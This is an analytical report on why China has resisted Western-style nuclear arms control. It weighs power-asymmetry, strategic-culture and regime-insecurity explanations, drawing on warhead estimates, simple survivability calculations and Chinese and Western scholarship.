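# Why China Has Not Adopted Western Ideas of Nuclear Stability: Weakness, Strategic Culture or Regime Insecurity

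## The disagreement and the ideas needed to follow it

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and is one of the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, alongside the United States, Russia, Britain and France. For most of the time since, it has kept a small arsenal, and it has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons (the policy of no first use). It has also stayed out of the arms control agreements between the two largest nuclear powers. In 1972, after the Soviet Union had spent two decades catching up, Washington and Moscow agreed to cap their long-range missile launchers and restrict defences against missiles. Later treaties added limits on warheads, regular exchanges of data, and inspections of each other's bases. China has never accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal or had its warheads counted by foreign inspectors.

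In November 2026, Xi Jinping received Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and said they were committed to "maintaining strategic stability". According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. Such a commitment is easier to sign when its main term has more than one meaning. In the narrow Western sense, strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons. Chinese leaders often use the term more broadly to mean the soundness of the whole political relationship. This section starts with the narrow sense because the treaties grew out of it.

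### Two sides and their missiles

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each have 100 missiles in underground silos, with one warhead on each missile, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be sure of destroying it. If A fires all its missiles at B's silos, it destroys 50 of B's missiles and has none left. B can then fire its remaining 50 at A's cities. B therefore has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A has one too, because the result would be the same if B attacked first. This condition, in which each side can retaliate and neither can prevent the other from doing so, is called mutual vulnerability.

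Mutual vulnerability is supposed to produce both crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability means that neither government gains by firing first in a crisis, so neither has much reason to fear that the other is about to, and both can wait. Arms-race stability means that neither has much reason to build more weapons in the years before a crisis. If A adds 20 missiles, it can destroy 60 of B's 100 silos instead of 50, but B can still destroy A's cities with its remaining 40 missiles. The extra missiles don't help A, and B has no pressing reason to build more in response.

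If A now puts three warheads on each missile, it can use 67 missiles to aim two warheads at each of B's silos and keep 33 missiles in reserve. If B does the same, the situation gets worse, because each side can then win by disarming the other first, and both governments know it. B could instead prepare to launch its missiles as soon as satellites or radars indicate an attack, before the incoming warheads land. That preserves B's second strike, but a false alarm could then start a war.

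A's new warheads are a means of damage limitation, which covers all efforts to reduce an enemy's retaliation. A state can destroy the enemy's weapons before launch, which strategists call counterforce, or intercept them afterwards with missile defences. Doing both is much more effective than doing either alone. If A has 20 interceptors, each with an even chance of hitting its target, they would stop about ten missiles from B's full salvo of 100. But if A's first strike destroys all but ten of B's missiles, A can fire two interceptors at each survivor, and on average only two or three will get through. A state with a small arsenal can therefore feel threatened by defences that would do little against a large one.

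Mutual vulnerability does not require equal arsenals. If country A had 1,000 missiles and country B had 100, but B kept them on trucks that A could not find, B could still retaliate and A would still have reason to hold back. Chinese specialists call mutual vulnerability between two very unequal arsenals "asymmetric strategic stability", and they apply the term to China and the United States. In *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, Kaufman and Waidelich surveyed Chinese civilian and military texts, mainly from 2017 to 2022, and found most writers content with this position. These writers held that China, as a "medium" nuclear power, did not need to match the American arsenal as long as its own retaliation remained certain. They added that the stronger side must not undermine the weaker side's second strike, and that if it does, the weaker side has to build up its forces.

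### Four things that "divergence" can mean

The statement that China has not adopted Western ideas of stability combines several claims that can be true or false separately. One concerns concepts, or whether Chinese strategists and leaders think about the problem in the terms just described. The others concern negotiated limits, transparency with inspection, and force posture, which is what a state builds, where it keeps its weapons and how quickly it could fire them. In this report, convergence means movement towards shared practice on any one of these.

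Many Chinese specialists understand strategic stability much as Western ones do. In most of the Chinese texts that Kaufman and Waidelich read, it means that rivals have nothing to gain from escalating a conflict to nuclear war or from an arms race, which is very nearly the Western definition. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, likewise finds that many Chinese nuclear experts have largely accepted the term in its Western sense, though in his account China's political leaders never have.

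China departs furthest from Western ideas of nuclear stability on negotiated limits, though it did sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. Leveringhaus, in *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements*, credits the country's community of weapons scientists and arms control experts with helping to bring that about. The treaty has yet to enter into force, and American officials accuse China of breaking it with a small explosion in June 2020, which China denies. A ban on test explosions makes new kinds of warhead harder to develop, but it does not limit the number of weapons.

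China has never published the size of its arsenal, but neither have most nuclear-armed states, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the United States and Russia, China has never joined a treaty under which it tells a rival how many nuclear weapons it has and lets the rival check. It does have an agreement with Russia under which each announces some missile launches to the other, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). It also warned the United States and four other countries before it fired an unarmed intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. On inspection, CNN reported in October 2026 that China had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it within days, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States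 Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

China's force posture has long looked quite unlike those of the United States and Russia. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. They think China stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from its missiles. But the U.S. Department of Defense judges that China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and is working towards the ability to launch a counterstrike before enemy warheads land. That would bring Chinese practice closer to American and Russian practice, but it would also bring in the danger of false alarms, so convergence on posture does not always improve crisis stability.

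A Chinese physicist may thus define stability exactly as an American colleague does, while the Chinese government builds silos of a kind Americans would recognise and gives notice of a missile test, but will not discuss a ceiling on warheads. Whether China is "converging" therefore depends on whether the question is about its experts' ideas, its weapons, its notice of tests or its willingness to discuss limits.

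The Western side of the comparison has also changed. The United States and Russia stopped publishing treaty data on their deployed forces in 2023, and New START, the last treaty that limited their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The two countries have, for now, let lapse the half-century practice of arms control that China has declined to join.

### The three arsenals in 2026

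The usual public source for warhead numbers is the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington. Its running tally, *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), has since been updated to the start of 2026. In the tally, "military stockpile" means the warheads that the armed forces hold for use. The total also includes retired warheads that are still intact but awaiting dismantlement.

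| State | Military stockpile | Total with retired warheads | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | about 5,420 | start of 2026 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| United States | about 3,700 | about 5,042 | start of 2026 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| China | about 620 | about 620 | start of 2026 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| China, official US figure | "low 600s" | not given | end of 2024 | U.S. Department of Defense |

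These numbers are not equally reliable. The American figure is based on an officially released count of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's total at about 4,600 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda think it is closer to 4,400. SIPRI's January 2026 estimate for China is also about 620, but it does not independently confirm the figure because the same researchers produce both sets of estimates.

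The agreement with the Pentagon also settles little. When Kristensen and colleagues add up the Chinese missiles, submarines and bombers that outsiders can observe, they reach the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Their total of 620 therefore includes many warheads that they assume China has already made for missiles still being brought into service. The estimate may well be right, but it relies on the American government's word more than the matching figures suggest.

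How far China is behind the United States depends a good deal on what one counts. The United States has about six times as many warheads in its military stockpile and about fifty times as many deployed with missiles and bombers. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has deployed 34 and the United States about 1,770. But Kristensen and Korda put China ahead of both the United States and Russia in launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles in January 2026. China's warhead total has more than doubled since 2019, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030.

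### Three explanations

The simplest account, the power-asymmetry explanation, is that China resists arms limits and inspections because it is the weaker side. A ceiling agreed today would write China's inferiority into a treaty, and inspections would help a stronger enemy find the weapons it would want to destroy first. If this account is right, China should stop resisting as the gap closes.

Other writers point to strategic culture, the lasting beliefs about war, force and security that a state's decision-makers share and that shape its choices independently of the balance of power. If Chinese leaders believe that security comes from sound political relations and not from formulas about missiles, they would still believe this even with an arsenal as large as the American one.

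Another possible explanation is regime insecurity, a ruling party's fear of losing power. This fear leads the party to see foreign rivals as a political threat and to guard information. Zhao reports that for Chinese leaders, a stable relationship requires, first of all, that the United States be willing to accept the legitimacy of China's political system. No number of warheads could secure that acceptance, and a party with such fears would have political reasons to keep inspectors out.

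Which account is right matters for arms control. If weakness is the cause, the buildup that alarms Washington is also bringing a treaty closer, because China will have less reason to refuse one as it grows stronger. American restraint might also help, since Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the extent of China's expansion will depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds. If the cause is culture or the party's fears, China could reach parity and still refuse limits and inspectors, with far more weapons than it has now.

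Anyone who blames weakness has to say which gap must close. Parity can mean equal warhead numbers, equally secure retaliation, equal national power, or recognition as an equal. Equal warhead numbers are a long way off. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the present expansion will produce them, and even the 1,500 warheads that the Pentagon once projected for 2035 would be less than half of today's American stockpile. Secure retaliation could come much sooner, since it depends on how many weapons would survive an attack and get past the defences, and B achieved it with 100 missiles against 1,000. Two people who both blame weakness could therefore expect China to negotiate in quite different decades, depending on which kind of parity they mean.

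## How weakness alone could explain China's position

If the power-asymmetry explanation is right, a democracy with China's arsenal and China's rival would also have refused limits on its arsenal and inspections. Beijing's position would depend on whether enough of its weapons could survive an attack to retaliate, and could be explained without Chinese history or Communist Party politics.

### A force of 20 and a force of 400

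An attacker has to worry about the warheads that would land on its own territory after its first strike. If each missile carries one warhead, their number is:

arriving warheads = missiles × share surviving a first strike × share getting past defences

Suppose one country has 20 missiles and another has 400. Each missile has a one-in-ten chance of surviving an attack, and the attacker has eight interceptors, each with an even chance of hitting its target. The survival and interceptor figures are invented for illustration.

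| | 20 missiles | 400 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors | 2 | 40 |
| Share getting past eight interceptors | about 6% | 90% |
| Expected arriving warheads | about 0.1 | 36 |

If an attacker has eight interceptors, each with a 50 percent chance of stopping a warhead, their value depends on how many warheads the other country can fire back. If two are coming, the attacker can fire four interceptors at each, which leaves each warhead a one-in-sixteen chance of getting through. If 40 are coming, the attacker can shoot at only eight and stops four on average. The same eight interceptors therefore stop almost all of the smaller retaliatory strike but only a tenth of the larger one.

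The small country also depends more on luck. Even without any interceptors, there is about a 12 per cent chance that none of its 20 missiles survives. For the force of 400 that chance is negligible, at least if the missiles survive or die independently of each other. (An attack that cut the whole force off from its commanders would be another matter.)

Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reversed this calculation in the Pugwash Newsletter (2001) by asking how many missiles China would need. He assumed that a few warheads on American cities would be enough. He reasoned that the United States had left Korea and Vietnam without winning after tens of thousands of American casualties, and that one large bomb on a big city would cause many more. His answer depended mainly on where China kept its missiles. Against an American force of about 3,500 warheads, China would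 need 1,200 missiles in silos, 167 on vehicles confined to roads or railways, 30 on submarines, or 22 on vehicles that could drive off the road.

Those figures assume no missile defence. The United States was then planning about 100 interceptors, and Li assumed that two would stop one warhead, so the system could stop 50. If China wanted five warheads to land, 55 missiles would have to survive a first strike. It would therefore need 110 missiles if half survived, 550 if a tenth survived, and 2,750 if one in fifty did. Li's own figures ranged from one hundred to several thousand. At a survival rate of one in ten, every additional 100 interceptors would add 500 missiles to the requirement.

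A government in this position doesn't know what limit on its arsenal it could accept, because that depends on defences its rival has yet to build. Li wrote in *China's Potential to Contribute to Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament* that the easy response for China was to keep the option of a build-up open. In 2001 he thought decoys were a much simpler and more efficient way to defeat the planned American system than extra warheads. But he also thought that some of China's countermeasures had to be visible to the Americans to deter them, and new missiles are easier to see than decoys.

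### Why a small force hides

For about two decades after it acquired intercontinental missiles in 1980, China had roughly twenty that could reach the United States, all in silos. By Li's account, American intelligence had found about two dozen, and they would have had very little chance of surviving an attack. But China neither confirmed nor denied any outside estimate, so an American president could not rule out that a few more missiles existed and would survive. That possibility deterred an attack. Li called this practice of hiding the size of a small arsenal quantitative ambiguity.

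Suppose an attacker has located 20 missiles and can destroy them all, but sees a one-in-four chance that it has missed another four, which could destroy up to four cities. Truthfully declaring its total would hurt the small country whether it has 20 missiles or 24. If the total is 20, the attacker no longer has to fear retaliation. If it is 24, the attacker learns that it has four more to find, and roughly when it can stop looking. A country with 400 missiles that expected 40 to survive an attack would lose almost nothing by publishing its total.

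Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, argued that the right question to ask about China is how much doubt an attacker needs to be deterred, rather than the Cold War question of how many weapons are enough. He cited British defence secretary Denis Healey's rule of thumb that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. In every case, China's ability to retaliate was far from assured, and he concluded that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence.

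Ambiguity about numbers works less well against a rival with good sensors and some interceptors, because even a thin defence might stop the few missiles the sensors miss. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, Li says that American detection improved until hiding the number of missiles was no longer enough, and China turned to mobile missiles and submarines. But it remained secretive about numbers. In 2020 the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department said that China still kept "a certain degree of ambiguity", according to Lo in *American hostility means China can't come clean on its nuclear arsenal*.

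Mobile missiles also depend on secrecy. Wu wrote in 2013 that China's mobile missiles spent peacetime in garrisons or underground facilities, where an attacker could trap them by destroying the entrances, and that they could launch only from sites crews had surveyed in advance. A map of the tunnels and launch sites would have been far more useful to an attacker than a count of the missiles.

### What inspectors could give away

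Under the START treaty of 1991, Washington and Moscow gave each other the coordinates and site diagrams of their long-range forces and promised not to conceal them in ways that impeded verification. Suppose similar disclosures raised an attacker's chance of destroying each missile from 90 to 95 per cent. That would halve the expected number of survivors, leaving one from the force of 20 and 20 from the force of 400. All eight interceptors could then target the small country's one remaining warhead, which would have less than half a per cent chance of getting through, while 16 of the large country's 20 would still arrive. *Trilateral arms control initiative* (Wu, 2019) concluded that inspections of the American-Russian kind would undermine China's deterrent, which relies on concealment and mobility.

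The problem is a general one, as Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, showed with a model of two states. State B could secretly build weapons, and state A wants to be sure that it doesn't. In a deal, A rewards B for holding back and withdraws the reward if it catches B cheating. Leaving out the discount that both apply to the future, B complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

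Here S is the largest reward A can offer, which comes from the costs of arming and conflict that the deal saves. λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that A detects a programme that has not yet succeeded, G is B's gain from success compared with being punished, and k is the programme's cost. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating and the right side is its expected gain. If S is 10, λ is 0.1, G is 60 and k is 1, B complies only if τ is at least 44 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

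There is also a maximum level of monitoring that a deal can survive. The access that lets A detect cheating may also show it where B's forces are and how to destroy them, and beyond some level A would do better to attack, or to arm itself, than to keep the deal. If that level is 60 per cent in the example, any monitoring between 44 and 60 per cent will support a deal. If it is 40 per cent, no deal is possible, even though both governments would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find that without this second limit the two states could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could accept enough monitoring to make cheating pointless. Fear of cheating is therefore not enough to explain why arms control is rare.

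The historical cases include Britain, a democracy. Between the world wars it resisted inspections of land and air forces, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen. It did sign treaties limiting battleships, which were too big to hide, so the treaties needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union's long refusal of inspections looks similar at first sight.

The power-asymmetry explanation fits Iraq after 1991 less well. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even though he had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996. The sites they wanted to see included his palaces and the office responsible for his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The trade-off was as severe as it would be for a small missile force, but the danger was a coup. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for states that control the press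 and keep military and political secrets in the same places. A Chinese refusal to admit inspectors therefore fits regime insecurity as well as weakness.

The trade-off also explains China's refusal of inspections better than its refusal to cap silos or disclose its warhead total. Satellites can count silos, so a cap on them need not involve visits, and a national warhead total would not reveal where the warheads are. In the same article that warned against American-style inspections, Wu blamed China's secrecy on political and cultural tradition and thought that China could reveal much more without endangering its security. That was debatable in 2019, when China had about 290 warheads, because even a total might have helped an attacker judge how many it had missed. With about 620 warheads, it is harder to see how disclosing the total would help an attacker.

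### What a limit does to the smaller arsenal

The terms of a treaty can hurt the weaker side even without inspections. The table below starts from estimates of the two military stockpiles by Kristensen and colleagues. The last row shows what happens without a treaty if China reaches the 1,000 warheads that the Pentagon expects by 2030 and the United States keeps its stockpile the same size.

| Arrangement | United States | China | Ratio |
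|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 3,700 | 620 | 6 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | 1,000 | up to 1,000 | 1 to 1 if China builds up to it |
| Both cut by half | 1,850 | 310 | 6 to 1 |
| Freeze | 3,700 | 620 | 6 to 1 |
| No treaty, 2030 | 3,700 | 1,000 | just under 4 to 1 |

An equal ceiling favors the country with the smaller arsenal. At 1,000 warheads, the United States would have to cut 2,700 while China could add 380. In 2019 the Trump administration proposed bringing China into New START, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each. Under the counting rules of the START treaties, China had almost no deployed warheads, as Li had pointed out in 2011, because it stored its warheads apart from its missiles. The cap would not have required China to make any cuts, so if weakness explains its refusal, the problem must have been the inspections or the absence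 of any limit on American interceptors.

Proportional cuts would be much worse for China than for the United States, even though they look fair. If a tenth of China's warheads survive an attack and the United States has 40 interceptors, each with a 50 percent chance of stopping a warhead, about 42 Chinese warheads would arrive today. If both sides halved their warheads, about 13 would. This calculation somewhat overstates the harm to China, because the United States would also have fewer weapons to attack with. That reduction matters a good deal if the Chinese missiles are in silos, but less if they are mobile. In Li's estimates, shrinking the American force from about 3,500 warheads to 1,000 reduced the number of silo missiles China needed from 1,200 to 430, but it still needed 30 submarine missiles.

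A freeze would not require either side to give up warheads, but it would prevent China from adding the 380 it is expected to add by 2030. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* put the American lead at roughly 11 to 1 in 2022, and the ratio has been moving in China's favour for some time. A state that is catching up has little reason to agree to a freeze.

Washington could also offer China a separate, lower limit. An article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, argued that Beijing had long tolerated a smaller arsenal by choice but would see a treaty requiring one as a form of containment. China's official demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first is what one would expect from a government that dislikes every case in the table except those in which the gap narrows.

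### Which gap would have to close

Each of the four kinds of parity gives a different forecast of when China's resistance should soften.

If weakness alone explains China's position, and parity means equal numbers of warheads, we should expect China to refuse unequal ceilings for decades but accept an equal one as soon as Washington offers to cut its stockpile to China's level. Even at the pace implied by the Pentagon's projection for 2030, China would not match the present American stockpile before the late 2050s, though American cuts could close the gap sooner.

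China might instead count as strong enough once it could reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack. Talmadge (2021) told a US congressional commission that many of China's recent changes seemed aimed at making its forces survivable, and so at mutual vulnerability with the United States. A few hundred missiles might achieve that this decade if enough of them are mobile or at sea. If weakness explains China's secrecy, its officials should then become more open about the size of the arsenal, which a strong force can reveal at least risk, and later perhaps about where the weapons are. But China needs a larger force with every interceptor the United States adds, so it could double its arsenal and be no closer to feeling secure. Its willingness to accept arms limits would therefore depend on American restraint in missile defence, and the two countries would probably bargain hard over those defences.

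National power is broader than nuclear strength and includes the economy, technology and conventional forces. A government that expects to be stronger in ten years has a reason to delay negotiations, because it would get better terms then. By this logic, China would put off negotiations while it believes it is rising, even if its nuclear forces are already secure, and would become more interested when it believes its rise has slowed.

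China's recognised status could change without any country building or dismantling a weapon. Glaser and Fetter (2016) report that Chinese experts have complained that Washington will not answer the question "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?" If a lack of recognition explains China's position, that position should visibly change if the United States says it accepts mutual vulnerability, or if China is included in negotiations as a third great nuclear power. China should still reject a separate, lower ceiling on its forces, even one that is militarily comfortable. This version of the weakness explanation is the hardest to distinguish from the cultural and political explanations, because wanting to be treated as an equal is partly a matter of pride. But wanting equal treatment is still a narrower aim than wanting Washington to accept the legitimacy of Communist rule.

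All versions of the weakness explanation share some testable predictions. Other nuclear powers should have refused similar measures when they were weak and relented as they grew stronger. The more a disclosure would help an attacker, the more China should resist it. Chinese specialists should explain the refusals by pointing to vulnerable missiles and American defences, and China's positions should shift when those conditions change. If China had a force that could plainly survive an attack and penetrate those defences, but still would not publish how many weapons it has or discuss a cap on silos, only the versions based on numbers, national power or status could still explain the refusal.

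### The choices a weak state has

China's policy cannot be deduced from its weakness alone, because a weak state can either race to build up its forces or keep them small and hidden, as China did for decades. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned that American capabilities could put China under strong pressure to expand its forces, or to change its strategy to launching on warning or fighting a limited nuclear war.

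A weak state can also gain much from arms control that limits a stronger one. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, counts advantage among the aims that states pursue through arms control, alongside disarmament and stability. China benefited from the 1972 treaty restricting American missile defences without signing it, and around 2000 it backed a Russian proposal at the United Nations to preserve the treaty. Li suggested in 2011 that China could go further and offer commitments of its own, keeping its warheads off its missiles and limiting its stock of bomb material, in return for American and Russian cuts. That bargain would also have suited a weak state, and China would mostly have been promising to do what it was already doing.

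China's own record is hard to explain by weakness alone. Its long-range force stayed about the same size through the 1980s and 1990s, when it was most vulnerable, and has grown fastest since China became richer and harder to disarm. A defender of the power-asymmetry explanation can answer that China was poor then and that American defences were still only plans. But by 2011, when the United States was developing those defences, Li judged that China had the money and technology to build up quickly and was choosing not to. The retaliation formula gives the number of warheads that would arrive, but not how many a country's leaders will consider enough. Chinese leaders seem to have been satisfied for a long time with a modest chance of landing a few, and the balance of power does not explain why they were, or why they would have changed their minds.

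## How culture or fear for the regime could explain it

For decades, China's nuclear force was so vulnerable that it would have alarmed an American strategist. Chinese leaders may have had different beliefs about what nuclear weapons were for, or the explanation may lie in Communist Party politics and what the party's leaders fear might happen to them.

### Snyder, Gray and the problem of testing culture

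The idea of strategic culture grew out of American planning for nuclear war with the Soviet Union. In the 1970s planners were developing options for limited nuclear war, in which the United States would hit a few targets, hold back the rest of its force and expect Moscow to do the same. In *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Snyder (1977) warned that Soviet leaders might not cooperate. He argued that their country's history, institutions and politics had given them their own approach to strategy, and that mutual restraint during a nuclear war went against their deeply rooted beliefs.

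Snyder qualified his claim. He acknowledged that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that beliefs could change slowly as technology or other conditions changed, and that the pressures of a crisis might outweigh doctrine. His claim was also about fighting a war, not about arms control. By 1977 the Soviet Union had already signed limits on its missile launchers, so an unusual view of nuclear war evidently didn't rule out treaties.

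Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, defended a much broader version of the idea, in which culture includes a community's lasting ideas, traditions and habits of mind, and also the behaviour that expresses them. He writes that Germans "cannot help but be Germans", even when they have to fight in a way they would not choose. Britain had a maritime tradition but sent a huge army to continental Europe in the First World War. Gray argues that British culture explains why that role felt so foreign to the British, but not why they took it on.

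This makes it hard to use his version to settle anything about China, because one could call Beijing's behaviour cultural whether it refused inspections or accepted them. Gray would probably not mind, since he wants culture to help people interpret behaviour and thinks it is much less useful for predicting it. He also applies the argument to American analysts, some of whom believed they had discovered universal truths about strategic stability. He regards that confidence as a product of American culture.

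The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston thought such broad definitions made the concept untestable. He complained that the early writers had included both thought and action in it, along with technology, geography, ideology and past behaviour, any of which might be a rival explanation. If culture includes behaviour, nobody can check whether culture causes behaviour. In *Strategic Culture and China*, Scobell (2005) gives the circular version of the argument: "Chinese act like this because this is how Chinese act."

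### What Johnston found in the Chinese classics

*Cultural Realism* (Johnston, 1995) tried to do better by separating ideas from actions. It looked for beliefs about how common conflict is, whether one side's gain is always the other's loss, and how well violence works. People who think conflict is constant, disputes are zero-sum and force is effective should prefer attack to defence and defence to compromise, while people with the opposite beliefs should rank these options in reverse.

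Johnston began with the Seven Military Classics, a collection compiled in 1083 that includes Sunzi's *Art of War* and was the basis of the imperial military examinations. He used cognitive mapping, which charts the actions that a text links to particular results, and a separate analysis of the texts' symbolic language to see whether they ranked strategic options the same way. If they had not, there would have been no single strategic culture. He then applied similar techniques to policy papers on the Mongols by Ming dynasty (1368–1644) officials, and compared the officials' preferences with what the dynasty did.

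The texts were fairly consistent, but not peaceful. Johnston called their outlook "parabellum", after the Latin maxim that anyone who wants peace should prepare for war. It favoured striking first when conditions allowed, and Confucian talk of virtue served mainly to make policy look legitimate. Ming officials thought similarly and advised restraint mainly when the military balance was against them. Johnston concluded that China's power politics came more from ideas than from its position among other states. He also concluded that strategic cultures may differ less between countries than proponents of the concept assume.

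Esherick (1997), in a review of *Cultural Realism*, admired the rigour but doubted some of the coding. He objected that Johnston attributed restraint to military weakness without asking whether Chinese political preferences had kept the army weak, and counted an attack on Mongols who were raiding inside Ming territory as an "offensive" use of force. The book cites studies finding that Communist China used violence in 72 per cent of its foreign policy crises, against 27 per cent for the Soviet Union and 18 per cent for the United States. These figures show that China has not been especially peaceful, but they depend on what counts as a crisis and don't show that the classics were responsible.

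Other scholars read the tradition differently. Scobell thinks its Confucian side makes leaders readier to use force, because those who sincerely believe that China is peace-loving can regard almost any use of force as defensive. *Sunzi the Military Classics and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (2026) finds a preference for striking first, by surprise and with overwhelming force, and then withdrawing once the enemy has learned its lesson. Because a few old books support such different conclusions, it would be rash to base an explanation of missile policy on them.

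If Johnston is right, his finding also makes it harder to attribute China's position on arms control to culture. While China is weak, a tradition that recommends patience when weak and force when strong predicts the same conduct as the power-asymmetry explanation. The predictions differ only as China catches up. A parabellum China would use its new strength to press for more, while the power-asymmetry explanation predicts that China would relax about limits and inspections.

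In *Caveat Emptor*, a later talk, Johnston (2023) described several strategic cultures competing within China. One combines Maoist ideas of struggle with a Leninist fear of ideological contamination, another is ordinary power politics, and a liberal one trusts trade and international institutions to contain conflict. He also warned against "maximum difference imaging", or assuming that a rival must think the opposite way to oneself. Americans do this when they credit the Chinese with a special gift for long-term deception, and Chinese writers do it when they contrast American hegemonism with their own inherent peacefulness.

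### Li Bin's Chinese way of thinking about security

Li Bin bases his case for a distinct Chinese outlook on modern nuclear policy and hardly at all on ancient texts. His introduction to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao, 2016) compares two explanations for China's small arsenal. If China thinks much like other countries and built few weapons because it was poor, it will build as many as the United States and Russia when it is richer, but if its thinking is different, it may not. Li and Zhao hold that the differences come from separate nuclear philosophies as well as from military strength and the security environment.

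Li (2015), in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, says American analysts usually start with an enemy and assess its capability and intentions, while Chinese analysts start with a dangerous situation, whatever its source. For example, the George W. Bush administration considered a nuclear warhead for destroying deep bunkers. Its declared targets were in countries suspected of seeking nuclear weapons, and it would have added very little to American capabilities. Chinese experts still objected, because a more usable weapon would weaken the taboo against using any nuclear weapon.

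The American method would miss that worry, but it can be explained without a special Chinese philosophy. A state with a small arsenal and a promise not to use it first would do badly in a nuclear exchange, and so has more to gain from the taboo than a state with thousands of warheads. The Chinese defence white paper that Li cites also lists separatism in Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang among the country's dangerous situations. A government's worry about losing control of territory it claims could come from fear for its own rule as easily as from an old habit of thought.

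Li also describes a widespread belief that falling behind in technology invites attack. He traces it to the First Opium War, which began in 1839. Fear of lagging led China to work out how to build a neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill with radiation while limiting other damage, though China did not deploy it. When the United States began a large missile defence programme in 1983, Chinese scientists worried about the interceptors and about what else the Americans might discover while developing them. China set up a national high-technology programme in 1986 partly in response. American and Chinese specialists have often discussed the interceptors, but Li says their nuclear dialogues have ignored the worry about other discoveries.

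To judge stability, American analysts count the weapons that each side has deployed or plans to deploy. In Li's account, Chinese analysts also consider technologies that only one side has mastered, even if neither has built a weapon with them. A treaty that capped missile launchers would not address the danger they see in that gap.

Weakness alone could easily make a state with China's history fear lagging in military technology, since it had lost wars to better-armed countries. If the fear reflects a real gap, it should fade in each field where China catches up, whereas a fear rooted in strategic culture should outlast the gap, with Chinese leaders finding new fields to worry about. This is hard to test because the United States will probably stay ahead in some military technology for a long time, so the fear may always have a reasonable basis.

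Another of Li's examples is the word *weishe*, the usual Chinese translation of "deterrence". Western theorists distinguish deterrence, which uses a threat to stop an opponent from acting, from compellence, which uses one to make an opponent act. *Weishe* covers both. Li defends this with the case of a country that seizes a neighbour's territory with conventional forces and then threatens nuclear war if the neighbour tries to take it back. The threat alone is deterrence, but combined with the invasion it compels the neighbour to accept a loss. The distinction is also hard to apply to disputes that have lasted for decades, because the parties rarely agree on who first changed the status quo.

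In *China's Nuclear Idiosyncrasies and Their Challenges*, Lewis (2013) describes the practical effects he saw in unofficial meetings. American participants like to work through scenarios, including ones in which China's no-first-use pledge might break down. Chinese participants often hear these as threats. After at least three meetings, Lewis had to explain to furious Chinese experts and baffled Americans what had happened.

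Here too, power could have produced the same attitude. In a chapter of Li and Zhao's volume, the Chinese military researcher Xu Weidi writes that China repeatedly faced the risk of American or Soviet nuclear strikes between 1950 and 1969. A state facing such threats has little reason to care whether the other side calls them deterrence. Chinese specialists can also tell the two ideas apart despite using one word for both, as Li's clear explanation of the difference shows. Dislike of nuclear threats would be better evidence for culture if it persisted after China became able to make them. But according to Zhao, the Chinese military's newspaper in 2016 called the country's missile force a "trump card to awe and intimidate adversaries", which suggests little dislike of such threats.

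*Anquan*, the Chinese word for "security", also means "safety". Li argues that Chinese planners therefore consider protection against attack and accidents together. He thinks this helps explain why China kept its weapons at low readiness, since a force on higher alert may deter better but is more likely to launch by mistake. This is the least convincing of his examples. The Russian word *bezopasnost* also has both meanings, yet Russia keeps many of its missiles on high alert. A weak state might keep its warheads in storage simply because it has no good early-warning system. The meaning of *anquan* also had not changed when China began working towards launching its missiles before enemy warheads land.

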